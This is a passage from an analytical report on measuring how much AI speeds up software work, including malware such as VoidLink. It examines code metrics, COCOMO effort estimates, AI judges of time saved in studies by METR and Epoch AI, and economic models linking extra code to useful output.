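Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size..."*, objected to treating size as a confounding variable, because a confounder has to come first causally and developers can often measure a design's structure before its size. If an intricate design makes a program longer, adjusting for length removes part of the design's real effect. The objection is sound if the goal is to learn what causes faults. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) accepts a similar point but still doubts the value of metrics that correlate with size, because size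 is easy to measure.

The outcome of this debate hardly matters for measuring uplift. Even a score that perfectly captured how complex a program is would not measure output, because an attacker gains nothing from more branches in a program.

### Malware compared with ordinary software

Calleja and colleagues found little difference in code quality between their samples and the nine open-source programs. *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers* (Vouvoutsis, Patsakis and Casino, June 2026) instead describes malware as generally smaller, less documented and more complex per function than the software in its comparison group. The researchers obtained leaked source code for 658 malware projects and calculated code metrics for the 463 that their tool could handle. They compared these with 100 popular Python packages, 100 popular JavaScript packages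 and 49 open-source security tools.

The evidence for greater complexity is thin:

| Study | Malware, complexity per function | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Calleja and colleagues | Most samples 3 to 8 | 3.5 to 12.6 for nine programs |
| Vouvoutsis and colleagues | Median 2.58 | Medians from 2.01 to 2.66 |
| Li and colleagues | Average 3.73 | 2.06 for MalSource |

In the 2026 study, the malware median is within the range of the three benign groups. The first two studies' malware figures also differ from each other far more than malware differs from ordinary software in the 2026 study. The two teams used different tools, and Calleja and colleagues excluded every sample that contained assembly, which left 144. Programming language is another likely cause, since most of the malware in the 2026 study is in C or C++ and most of the comparison code is in Python or JavaScript. The researchers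 acknowledge that this could explain some of the differences.

The claim about size has a more basic problem. The study gives median sizes of 183.33 lines for malware and 259.74 for the Python packages. A median of whole numbers can only end in .0 or .5, so these cannot be line counts for whole projects. They look like averages per file. If so, the study shows that malware has shorter files than the Python packages and the security tools, and longer files than the JavaScript packages, but malware programs as a whole may not be smaller.

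The finding on documentation is stronger. The median malware project had 13 comment lines per 100 lines, compared with 26 to 29 in the three benign groups. MalSource shows a similar gap, although it reports no noticeable difference. Its malware has a median of 10.7 comment lines per 100 lines of code, compared with 23.4 for its nine ordinary programs. Malware authors may write fewer comments, or somebody may have removed comments before the code leaked.

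MASCOT adds many more specimens but doesn't settle the question, because Li and colleagues compared malware with older malware. They concluded that modern specimens are lighter and of higher quality. The average MASCOT specimen is 13% shorter than the average MalSource specimen, but the most common language in MASCOT is Python, whereas MalSource consists largely of assembly viruses. Their evidence for quality includes a rise in complexity from 2.06 to 3.73, which most engineers would take as a sign of worse code.

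The lower figure is also hard to reconcile with the original study, where most samples scored between 3 and 8. It may be low because the average counts the 312 samples with assembly as zero, which would reduce an average of 6.5 for the other 144 to about 2.06.

*When do Software Complexity Metrics Mean Nothing?* (2016) argues that metric values depend so heavily on context that measurements from one project are of little use for understanding another. Vouvoutsis and colleagues conclude that code metrics alone can't reliably separate malware from ordinary software. The two comparisons seem to disagree about complexity mostly because they used different methods, and the only finding they share is a shortage of comments.

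A better use for such collections would be comparing AI-written malware with human-written malware that does the same job. Some of the material already exists, since *MASCOT-Android* (2026), a dataset of 1,093 Android specimens, contains traces of development with language models. Analysts could count functions by hand to find out how many more lines of code AI uses for each one.

### Whether these measures suit uplift studies

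Functional size is a better measure of output than lines of code because reformatting, comments and unused copied libraries don't affect it. VoidLink's test plugin wouldn't increase it either, because the plugin does nothing. A developer can still inflate functional size by adding functions that nobody needs. In the library program, for example, each extra report would add at least 4 points.

Functional size is also harder to measure. Someone has to read the specification, or work out from leaked source code what the program is for, and then decide what counts as a separate input or file. In a controlled trial this effort would often be wasted, because if both groups build the same tool to the same specification, the functional size is the same and the difference in productivity is the difference in time.

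Functional size is more useful when people finish different amounts of work. Researchers could award points only for functions that pass their acceptance tests, then compare the totals. The weights would need to change, though, because Albrecht's method gives the most points for maintaining stored data. An exploit that takes an expert weeks to write might earn fewer points than a library's book records. For the same reason, function points are a poor score for a dangerous-capability evaluation, where the hardest step may be a small part of the program.

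Complexity scores are worth recording only as a description of the code. They could help show whether AI-assisted programs will be harder to maintain, if researchers adjust for length and compare programs in the same language.

Neither kind of measure accounts for reliability. The library program scores 26 points even if it crashes every day, and Hira notes that the guidelines for both function points and COSMIC advise against using either method to size bug fixes. The leaked VoidLink files included ten successive versions of one program. If the later versions did the same job on more systems, or with fewer crashes, most of the work on them would add no functional size.

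Avoiding detection doesn't increase a program's functional size either. Two backdoors that accept the same commands have the same functional size, even if antivirus software catches one within an hour and misses the other for a year. The second is far more useful to an attacker who wants lasting access.

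## Estimated effort in person-hours

Person-hours look like the right unit for measuring uplift because they would include the time spent on design, debugging and testing, as well as the weeks it can take to make a backdoor harder to detect. An hour of work is also the same unit in every programming language.

In a trial, researchers can simply time people. When analysts find a finished program on a server, they need two numbers that they usually can't observe:

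$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{hours the work would take without AI}}{\text{hours the work took with AI}}$$

Dates left in the files may put a rough limit on the hours spent with AI. The hours the work would have taken without AI must be estimated, because nobody did it that way. A formula can estimate them from the program's length, or a person or an AI model can look at the work and judge how long it would take by hand.

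### The COCOMO formulas

Barry Boehm published COCOMO in 1981. Its simplest version is called basic COCOMO. For a small, experienced team with flexible requirements, the formulas are

$$E = 2.4 \times KLOC^{1.05} \qquad D = 2.5 \times E^{0.38}$$

where $KLOC$ is the number of lines in thousands, $E$ is effort in person-months and $D$ is duration in calendar months. Dividing $E$ by $D$ gives the average team size. Doubling a program's length multiplies the estimated effort by 2.07, but lengthens the schedule by only about a third, because the model assumes that a larger project gets more people.

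Managers normally want an estimate before a project starts, when they have to guess the number of lines. Hira points out that this number is hard to estimate until a project is nearly complete. An analyst with recovered source code can count the lines, which removes this source of error.

Calleja and colleagues applied COCOMO's small-team formulas to all 456 of their malware samples. They estimated that Zeus, a banking trojan from 2007 with 61,752 lines of code, took 18.1 months to develop, which implies a team of about ten. Their estimate for SpyNet was 27.7 months. The researchers call their figures lower bounds because they used COCOMO's lowest coefficients. They couldn't compare the estimates with real development times because they didn't know who had written most of the samples.

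They also found that estimated effort grew by about 11% a year, the same rate as lines of code. The formula makes effort almost proportional to length, so the two were bound to grow at nearly the same rate. The effort trend therefore adds no evidence, beyond the growth in length, that malware became more laborious to write.

### A thousandfold speed-up for VoidLink

Anyone can apply the same formulas to VoidLink's reported 88,000 lines:

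1. The effort is 2.4 × 88^1.05, or about 264 person-months.
2. The duration is 2.5 × 264^0.38, or about 21 months.
3. The team size is 264 ÷ 21, or about 13 people.
4. A person-month in COCOMO is 152 hours, according to Menzies, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation*, so the total is about 40,000 hours.
5. If one developer did the work in one 40-hour week, the speed-up is 40,000 ÷ 40, or about 1,000.

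The arithmetic is correct, but the result is not a valid measure of uplift.

The 40,000 hours are a much bigger problem than the 40 hours, but the 40 hours are the easiest part to question because nobody outside the project knows how long the developer worked. An 80-hour week would halve the speed-up to 500, and seven 40-hour weeks would reduce it to about 140.

The formula's only input is lines of code. For a program of this length, it amounts to assuming that people produce 2.2 lines an hour. By these figures, the VoidLink developer produced 2,200 lines an hour. The factor of 1,000 is the ratio of these two rates, and nobody observed the slower one.

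The estimate therefore has all the faults of a line count. In the invented example from the first section, COCOMO estimates 21 person-months for the 8,000-line version of the tool and 56 for the 20,000-line version, although both meet the same specification. Estimated effort produced per week then rises by a factor of 6.5, even though the time per build falls by a factor of only 2.5.

Copied material distorts the estimate in the same way. The 22,709-line packer that Cairuh and HexBot share would by itself produce an estimate of 64 person-months.

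The coefficients also have a narrow basis, because Boehm fitted them to 63 projects from the 1970s, in which people wrote the code. Length is a reasonable proxy for work when someone has to think about each line, type it and test it. A model can add a thousand lines with almost no human work, so length no longer indicates how much effort a program took. Even among human-written projects, the original COCOMO fitted custom software built to a specification but had increasing difficulty with business software and object-oriented programs, according to *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, which introduced a new version.

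A human team would probably have written fewer than 88,000 lines, left out some features and reused existing tools, so the hours needed to reproduce every line are not the hours that AI saved. COCOMO's estimate of 21 months is also about three times as long as the 30-week schedule in VoidLink's AI-written plan, and neither figure is based on observing people do the work.

### Choosing a version

COCOMO has several versions, which give different estimates. *Software cost estimation* (Heemstra, 1992) lists the coefficients of the intermediate version, which adjusts the estimate for 15 characteristics of the project, such as the quality of the programmers. COCOMO II, released in 2000, uses 22 characteristics. The table shows the estimates from these versions for 88,000 lines of code, with every characteristic rated average, again assuming one 40-hour week with AI.

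| Version | Type of project | Person-months | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Small team, flexible requirements | 264 | 1,000 |
| Intermediate | Small team, flexible requirements | 352 | 1,340 |
| COCOMO II | No separate types | 404 | 1,540 |
| Intermediate | Complex work under tight constraints | 603 | 2,290 |

The last row is arguably the best match for code that has to run inside an operating system's kernel, and using it more than doubles the estimated effort.

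The ratings affect the estimate even more. In the intermediate version, changing the ratings of both the analysts and the programmers from best to worst raises the estimate about fourfold. Researchers who studied VoidLink disagree about how skilled its developer was, so they would also disagree about these ratings.

Menzies and colleagues calculated that COCOMO II's effort estimate for a program of 88,000 lines can range from about 14 to about 38,000 person-months, depending on the project's ratings. No real project would have every rating at its extreme, but the range shows that length alone determines little of the estimate.

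### COCOMO's record on real projects

The best-known independent test is by Kemerer (1986), in *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models*, which appeared in full in 1987. He collected data on 15 completed projects at a consulting firm, mostly business programs in the language COBOL, and compared the actual effort with the estimates of four models, including COCOMO. For each project he calculated the relative error:

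$$\text{error} = \frac{|\text{estimate} - \text{actual}|}{\text{actual}}$$

The models' average errors ranged from 85% to 772%. Kemerer knew the final line counts, so bad guesses about length can't explain this.

Arnuphaptrairong (2016) reprints the individual results for intermediate COCOMO, where the average error was 584%. All 15 estimates were too high. The best was 1.8 times the actual effort, and the worst was 37 times, for a project that took 116 person-months. That project raises the average a lot, but the median estimate was still four times too high. These results undermine the idea that COCOMO gives a lower bound for malware.

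If the VoidLink estimate were too high by the same factors, the speed-up would fall from 1,000 to between 27 and 550. That would correct only for the formula's errors on human-written code, not for the problem of AI-written lines.

Other tests found smaller errors. Arnuphaptrairong also cites a 1985 study of 33 projects in which COCOMO's average error was 166%. Toka and Turetken, in *Accuracy of Contemporary Parametric Software Estimation Models* (2013), tested COCOMO II on 51 projects completed since 1997. After they excluded five projects with errors above 500%, the average error was 74% for effort and 91% for duration. They could fill in only 11 of the model's 27 inputs from the project records, so they set the rest to average. Someone studying leaked malware would usually know even less about how the project was run.

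COCOMO does better when people have recorded the project's characteristics properly. Menzies and colleagues tested COCOMO II on four collections of projects with full ratings of these characteristics, including NASA projects up to 2010, and no newer method ranked above it. On three of the four, it was clearly better than estimating from lines of code alone. Boehm co-wrote the paper, and one of those three collections was the data behind the original COCOMO, but the comparison is still good reason to think the ratings contain much of the useful information.

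Calibration, which means adjusting a model to fit local records, also helps. After Kemerer calibrated the models to the firm's own projects, the best of them explained 88% of the variation in effort. A company can calibrate a model if it has kept records of past projects. Malware analysts would need the actual hours spent on a set of malware projects, which criminals don't publish.

In an uplift study, COCOMO adds no information beyond the line count. It is also unsuitable for scoring a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a model could raise its score just by writing more code.

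### Experts' estimates

A person who reads a program can see things that COCOMO ignores, such as whether 1,000 lines are a difficult algorithm or a table of constants. The quantity such a judge tries to estimate is human-equivalent effort, the hours a skilled person without AI would need to produce the same result. (Evaluators also use expert hours as a scale of task difficulty for models, which is a separate use.)

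Experts' estimates can also be badly wrong. Heemstra describes a test in which 14 experienced project leaders read about a real project as if it were about to start, though it had already taken 8 person-months. Their estimates averaged 28 person-months, with a standard deviation of 18. They then saw estimates from two software models, which averaged 28 and 49 person-months, and their final estimates again averaged 28. In another comparison, four specialists each applied a different model to the same project description. Their estimates ranged from about 113 person-months (17,100 hours) to 940 person-months.

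The errors don't always go in the same direction. Heemstra also cites measurements of 80 development activities that were planned at 3,203 hours and took 3,838. A fixed discount on experts' figures therefore wouldn't make them reliable. These people were estimating work in advance, though, and someone who can see the finished code has more information.

### AI models as judges of time saved

Experts need a long time to read thousands of programs, so researchers have started to use AI models instead. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take with and without AI. The average task was estimated to take about 90 minutes without AI.

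METR, a research organisation that studies what AI models can do, adapted this approach to programming. It analysed 5,305 transcripts from January 2026, in which seven of its technical staff worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-4o shortened each transcript but kept the changes to the code. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful parts. METR instructed GPT-5 to exclude rejected or abandoned work and time spent setting up AI agents.

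To estimate the time people spent with AI, METR counted every ten-minute window in which a person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was running several sessions. This method is rough because one short message adds ten minutes, while half an hour of reading code without typing adds nothing.

The time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times the time with it, depending on the person. The person with the highest ratio averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, and the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may explain some of the difference, but one person is too few to establish that.

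METR compared the AI judge's estimates with human estimates for 34 transcripts. On average the two were within a factor of two to three of each other, and their correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. This is encouraging, but the human figures were also estimates, since nobody had repeated the tasks without AI and timed them. Of the 34 human estimates, 26 came from the person who had done the work with AI.

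The organisation also found that, for one staff member, the number of lines committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the judge's estimates. It presents this as modest support for the judge, but the judge could equally be giving some credit for length, which would inflate its estimates for padded code.

The author of the METR study calls the savings a soft upper bound on uplift, for several reasons:

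- The judge usually gave longer times than the human estimators. When staff estimated their own savings for a few days, every answer was below the judge's central figure.
- The staff mostly work on tasks they specialise in, so they would need less time than the general engineer the judge had in mind.
- People use AI where they expect it to help. Someone who is four times as fast for half the day, and no faster for the other half, is only 2.5 times as productive overall.
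- People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. One staff member put 3.5 of 8 completed changes in this category, and they made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

Task substitution is the shift towards work that takes little effort with AI. For example, an attacker might add features to a tool because a model can write them in minutes.

### More than a day's work in a day

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a similar method to study Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its data cover 7,524 changes accepted into Codex's public repository between April 2025 and mid-June 2026. Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated how long one experienced engineer would need to produce each change without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle of the three estimates.

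They then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day, dividing the hours for a change equally among the days the contributor worked on it. The table gives the share of contributors' working days that reached 12 or 24 estimated hours.

| Period | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
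| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–mid-June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The 24-hour threshold is well chosen because no one can do more than 24 hours of unaided work in a day, so the researchers don't need to know how long the contributor worked.

The year-on-year comparison, from 2.0% to 8.2%, has a weak baseline because the 2.0% is only two days out of 101. But the shares for the rest of 2025 are even lower and come from many more days, so the increase in 2026 doesn't depend on those two days.

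An estimate of more than 24 hours of effort in one day does not prove AI assistance, however. The researchers inferred working days from the dates of commits, which are saved sets of changes. Someone who worked by hand for four days and committed everything on the fourth would appear to have done four days' work in one. A change in commit habits could therefore explain part of the trend.

The three AI judges agreed closely on which changes were larger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 on a logarithmic scale, but much less on the number of hours. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. An error of that size affects results that depend on a fixed threshold, such as the share of days above 24 hours. If the middle estimates were all half the true values, that share would be 25.1% in the latest period, because every day now listed at 12 hours or more would count.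 If they were all double the true values, only days listed at 48 hours or more would count.

Epoch AI also had the judges reconsider 20 changes with more time to reason. The median estimate shifted by 10.1%, and only one change moved to a different category. Giving the judges the full code and tools for reading files made almost no further difference. These results are evidence that the estimates are consistent, but not that they are accurate, because Epoch AI had no human estimates for these changes. It notes that METR's check doesn't apply directly, because METR's judge read whole transcripts.

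They treat their result as an upper bound on the time saved, because the judges estimated the time needed to write exactly the code that the project accepted. Without AI, the engineers would have built less, or built it differently. This holds only if the judges don't underestimate the hours. METR's comparison suggests that its judge tended to overestimate, but nobody has tested the direction of the error for Codex.

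### Calibrating a judge for malware

An AI judge could read VoidLink's source code today and estimate the effort in person-hours. Researchers would have to compare the judge's estimates with known times for similar programs and correct for any consistent error before relying on its estimate for VoidLink.

The known times should come from people who worked without AI and logged their hours as they went. Malware authors won't supply these records, but researchers could commission harmless programs with similar technical demands, such as drivers or tools for managing remote machines. Public programs would be less suitable because a model may have learned about their development history in training.

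The judge should also see only the information an analyst would have. METR's judge could tell from the transcripts whether the user accepted a result, and Epoch AI's judges had a written description of each change. An analyst examining recovered malware may have neither. A judge that is accurate with this context could be much less accurate without it.

Testing the judge only on human-written programs would miss the main difficulty, which is that AI may write longer code to do the same thing. Researchers could give one specification to two teams, one with AI and one without, and show the judge only the AI-assisted program. The correct estimate would be the hours the team without AI needed. They could also show the judge short and padded versions of the same program. A higher estimate for the padded version would show that code length biases the judge's estimates.

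The instructions need to specify whose hours the judge is estimating. A kernel specialist might finish VoidLink's hiding component in a fraction of the time a web developer would need, and "experienced software engineer" could describe either. Copied code also needs separate treatment. Epoch AI used titles to find and exclude six changes that contained code from elsewhere or code it had already counted. Malware has no such titles, so analysts would have to search for copied code before asking for an estimate.

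Calibration can remove a consistent bias, but it leaves random error. Suppose a calibrated judge is typically wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). If it estimates 1,000 hours for a program, the 95% range is roughly 170 to 6,000 hours. Across 25 programs with independent errors, the typical error of the average falls to a factor of about 1.2, so the judge could be useful for following trends in a large collection of malware. For a single program like VoidLink, if we also knew the hours spent with AI, the judge could distinguish a tenfold speed-up from a thousandfold one, but not a twofold speed-up from a fivefold one.

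## From more code to more useful work

Someone who writes eight times as much code with AI doesn't necessarily get eight times as much done, because writing code is only part of the job and some of the extra code may be of little use. Economists' models of production can convert a rise in code into a rough estimate of the rise in useful work. The simplest models estimate $U$, the factor by which useful output rises, from $M$, the factor by which code output rises, and $\beta$, the share of working time that people spent on coding before they had AI.

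### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computing, where it limits how much faster a program can run if only part of it speeds up. It applies to jobs too. If coding becomes $g$ times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-\beta) + \beta/g}$$

If coding takes up half the working time and becomes eight times as fast, total output rises by a factor of 1.78. Even infinitely fast coding would only double output, because the rest of the work would still take as long as before.

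An article from the publisher O'Reilly puts writing code at about 20% of a developer's work and concludes that eliminating it would give a 20% speed-up. More exactly, each job would take 20% less time, so a developer could do 25% more jobs.

The law assumes that each finished piece of work needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of everything else. On that assumption, if coding was half the work, a sensible developer would never write eight times as much code, because they could use at most twice as much. When people write eight times as much, either the extra code is partly replacing other work or they are wasting a lot of it.

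### The Cobb-Douglas model

The Cobb-Douglas model assumes that extra code can partly make up for other work, with diminishing returns. Useful output is

$$Y = C^{\beta}\, W^{1-\beta}$$

where $C$ is the amount of code and $W$ is the amount of other work. The effect of AI follows in four steps:

1. A developer has $T$ hours and spends $t$ of them coding, so $C = gt$ and $W = T - t$. Before AI, $g$ is 1.
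2. The developer chooses $t$ to make $Y$ as large as possible. This requires $\beta/t = (1-\beta)/(T-t)$, which gives $t = \beta T$.
3. The coding speed $g$ doesn't appear in that answer, so the developer codes for the same number of hours with AI as without it. Other work stays the same, and code rises by a factor of $M = g$.
4. Dividing output with AI by output without it gives

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

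If coding was half the work, doubling the code raises useful output by 41%, and an eightfold rise in code multiplies it by 2.83.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Merging code means accepting it into the shared codebase.) Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code as of May. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

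In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a note on what this figure implies. He set $M$ at 8 and $\beta$ at 0.5, which gives the 2.83 above. After allowing for several complications, he concluded that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, with a central estimate of a factor of about 2.5.

His calculation assumes that AI speeds up only coding. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The 8 is an average over contributors, so it could partly reflect a few people who merge very large amounts of code.

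### How much substitution matters

The Cobb-Douglas model makes a specific assumption about how easily code can replace other work. Kwa tested it with a more general model in which this is a variable, the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0$ code and other work are like left and right shoes, and Amdahl's fixed proportions apply. The Cobb-Douglas model is the case $\sigma = 1$, and at higher values code replaces other work more easily. The general formulas are

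$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)} \qquad M = \frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

With $M$ at 8 and $\beta$ at 0.5, Kwa obtained these results:

| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The estimate barely changes because two effects offset each other. When code is a poor replacement for other work, developers shift their time away from coding, so they write eight times as much code only if AI makes coding extremely fast. That speed frees many hours for other work. When code is a good replacement, each extra line is worth more, but developers also spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code.

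The offset works well only when $M$ is near $e^2$ (about 7.4), and Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that. COCOMO's estimate for VoidLink implies a thousandfold rise in lines per hour. With $M = 1{,}000$, the same formulas give a $U$ of 4 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, 32 if it is 1, and 251 if it is 2. The method is therefore not robust to the choice of $\sigma$ at the very large ratios that people quote for AI-written malware.

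Kwa considers values of $\sigma$ below 0.5 implausible, because they would require Anthropic's staff to be coding more than 23 times as fast while spending less than 17% of their time coding. But this assumes that people divide their time sensibly. If they write code because it is fun or because a manager counts how much they write, code output could rise eightfold even if code and other work are strong complements, and most of the extra code would contribute nothing.

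He also tried a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code. For example, if developers had split their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in total lines could come from writing low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. $U$ is 2.49 in that case, and ranged from 2.33 to 2.66 across the splits he considered plausible.

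### Longer code for the same function

None of these versions accounts for AI using more lines of code to do the same thing. Kwa estimated a correction from METR's early-2025 randomised trial, using the 10 developers who completed tasks both with and without AI. His central estimate is that AI-allowed tasks had 1.83 times as many added lines (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57), though he calls this verbosity factor "sketchy".

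Dividing the 8-fold rise in code by the central verbosity figure of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise in comparable code, which lowers the Cobb-Douglas estimate from 2.83 to 2.09. Using the ends of the verbosity figure's confidence interval instead gives estimates of 2.56 and 1.76. If low-stakes code also speeds up more than other code, the central figure gives a range of 1.84 to 2.08. So whether the estimate shows a doubling of researchers' output depends largely on a verbosity correction based on 10 people using older models.

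Other studies disagree even about the direction of the correction:

- In an experiment in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), solutions written with a language model averaged 75 lines, compared with 46 for unassisted ones. The assisted solutions also worked better, so some of the extra lines may have been useful.
- *SWE-CI* (2026) compared the changes that 20 models made to existing programs with human solutions to the same problems. The models consistently changed fewer lines.
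- *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that AI-generated code had roughly half as many lines as human code, probably because it left out error handling and unusual cases.

The right correction evidently depends on the task and on whether both versions do the same job. It also depends on when the lines are counted. *SWE-chat* (2026) examined real sessions with coding agents and found that only 59.4% of the code the agents produced survived into users' commits. Counting everything an agent generates would therefore inflate $M$ considerably compared with counting committed code.

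Kwa doubts that verbosity explains most of the rise at Anthropic. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level within two quarters. He doesn't think the newer models are much wordier. This is a reasonable argument against a verbosity factor far above 2, but a factor of 2 is enough to bring $U$ down to 2.

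### Disagreement within METR

Kwa says the conclusion is his own opinion and acknowledges that colleagues disagree. One of them, Nate Rush, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The Cobb-Douglas estimate would then be about 1.6. He also questions which group of people the eightfold figure describes.

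Kwa accepts that barely useful code is a problem. His examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. He thinks the true figure would fall below 2 only if the effects of such code, verbosity or poor use of time were very large.

The weakest number in the calculation may be $\beta$. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. Surveys of developers give very different figures depending on what counts as coding. Microsoft developers in *Time Warp* (2025) spent about 11% of their week coding and 9% debugging. The 21 developers in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) estimated that they spent 29% of their time writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. *Knowledge Activation*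 (2026) cites more than 60% for a broad definition that includes debugging and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

If $M$ is 8, $U$ is 1.26 when $\beta$ is 0.11 and 3.5 when $\beta$ is 0.6. The broader definitions probably suit merged code better, because developers normally have to test and debug code before they merge it. The three activities in the 21-person study add up to 53%, which is close to Kwa's assumption. But those developers worked at other companies, and nobody has published the figure for Anthropic's researchers.

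METR has since studied Anthropic directly. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

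This doesn't settle the argument, because the pace of model improvement depends on computing power as well as researchers. Kwa cites a rule of thumb in which the overall speed-up equals researcher uplift to the power 0.55 if computing power stays the same. By that rule, his researcher uplift of 2.83 would produce an overall speed-up of 1.77. Applied in reverse, the rule gives researcher uplifts of 1.2 and 6.9 for speed-ups of 1.1 and 2.9, even if AI caused all of the acceleration. Almost every estimate in the debate falls within that range.

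### More code, few extra releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, directly compares code with finished software, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compared how their activity changed. The table shows the effect of coding agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

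| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests (proposed changes) | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

Lines of code rose by a factor of 8.4, close to Anthropic's figure. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the Cobb-Douglas model predicts that useful output would rise by a factor of 2.9, but releases rose by a factor of only 1.2. The model would match that result only if $\beta$ were below 0.09.

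Releases are an imperfect measure of useful output, since one release may contain far more improvements than another. A developer who added twice as many features to each release would show no increase in releases. Anthropic's figure also counts merged code, which is further along in the development process than the changed lines counted in this study. Still, the gap is too wide to ignore. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

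Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release what AI writes. They used the results for an older tool that only completes code as people type to estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. By their estimates, unlimited growth in the output of one stage would raise the output of the next by at most 59% if human effort there stayed the same. Kwa's $\sigma$ is a different quantity, which describes how a person divides time between coding and everything else, but an elasticity as low as 0.25 is still a reason to doubt that extra code can easily make up for work elsewhere.

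Verbosity could explain some of the drop between lines and commits, but not the drop between commits and releases. Developers who adopt a tool may also be starting a busy period. To test for this, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. That is well below the 109% for coding agents, but it suggests part of the measured effect may not come from AI.

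### Task substitution

Even if every extra line worked, people may be using AI for jobs they previously had good reason to skip. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three quantities:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster people could do their pre-AI work with AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their present work would take without AI.
- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their present work is than their pre-AI work.

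In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day on documents and code changes. A document takes one hour with or without AI, while a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so the engineer needs some of each. The engineer does best by spending four hours on each, both before and after AI.

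| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
| Code changes per day | 0.8 | 4 |
| Value | 1.79 | 4 |
| Hours to do the old mix of work | 8 | 4.8 |
| Hours to do the new mix of work | 24 | 8 |

The old mix takes 8 hours without AI and 4.8 with it, an uplift of 1.67. The new mix would take 24 hours without AI and takes 8 with it, an uplift of 3. Value rises from 1.79 to 4, an uplift of 2.24. The time saved on the new mix therefore overstates the gain, because an engineer without AI would never have spent 20 hours on four code changes. The time saved on the old mix understates it, because it leaves out the benefit of making more code changes now that each takes less time.

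The value function is Cobb-Douglas with $\beta = 0.5$. The number of code changes rises fivefold, so $M^\beta = 5^{0.5} \approx 2.24$, which is the correct uplift in value. The formula works only because the engineer in the example divides time perfectly and every code change is equally good.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves that uplift in value lies between the other two if people divide their time as well as possible and doubling every kind of work doubles the total value. It also shows that uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by an arbitrarily large factor. This happens with tasks that nobody would do without AI because they take too long, but that people do in large numbers once AI makes them quick. The paper calls these Cadillac tasks. For example, one of its authors started building personal apps when a model could produce a working one in a single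 attempt. Each app would once have taken him months, and he had never thought one was worth that much time.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly worth having, but Anthropic had not assigned an engineer to spend four years on the problem, so counting them as four years of output probably overstates their value to the company.

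A speed-up calculated from an AI judge's estimate for a finished program measures uplift on new tasks, so it can overstate the gain in value even if the estimate is accurate.

### What technical workers report

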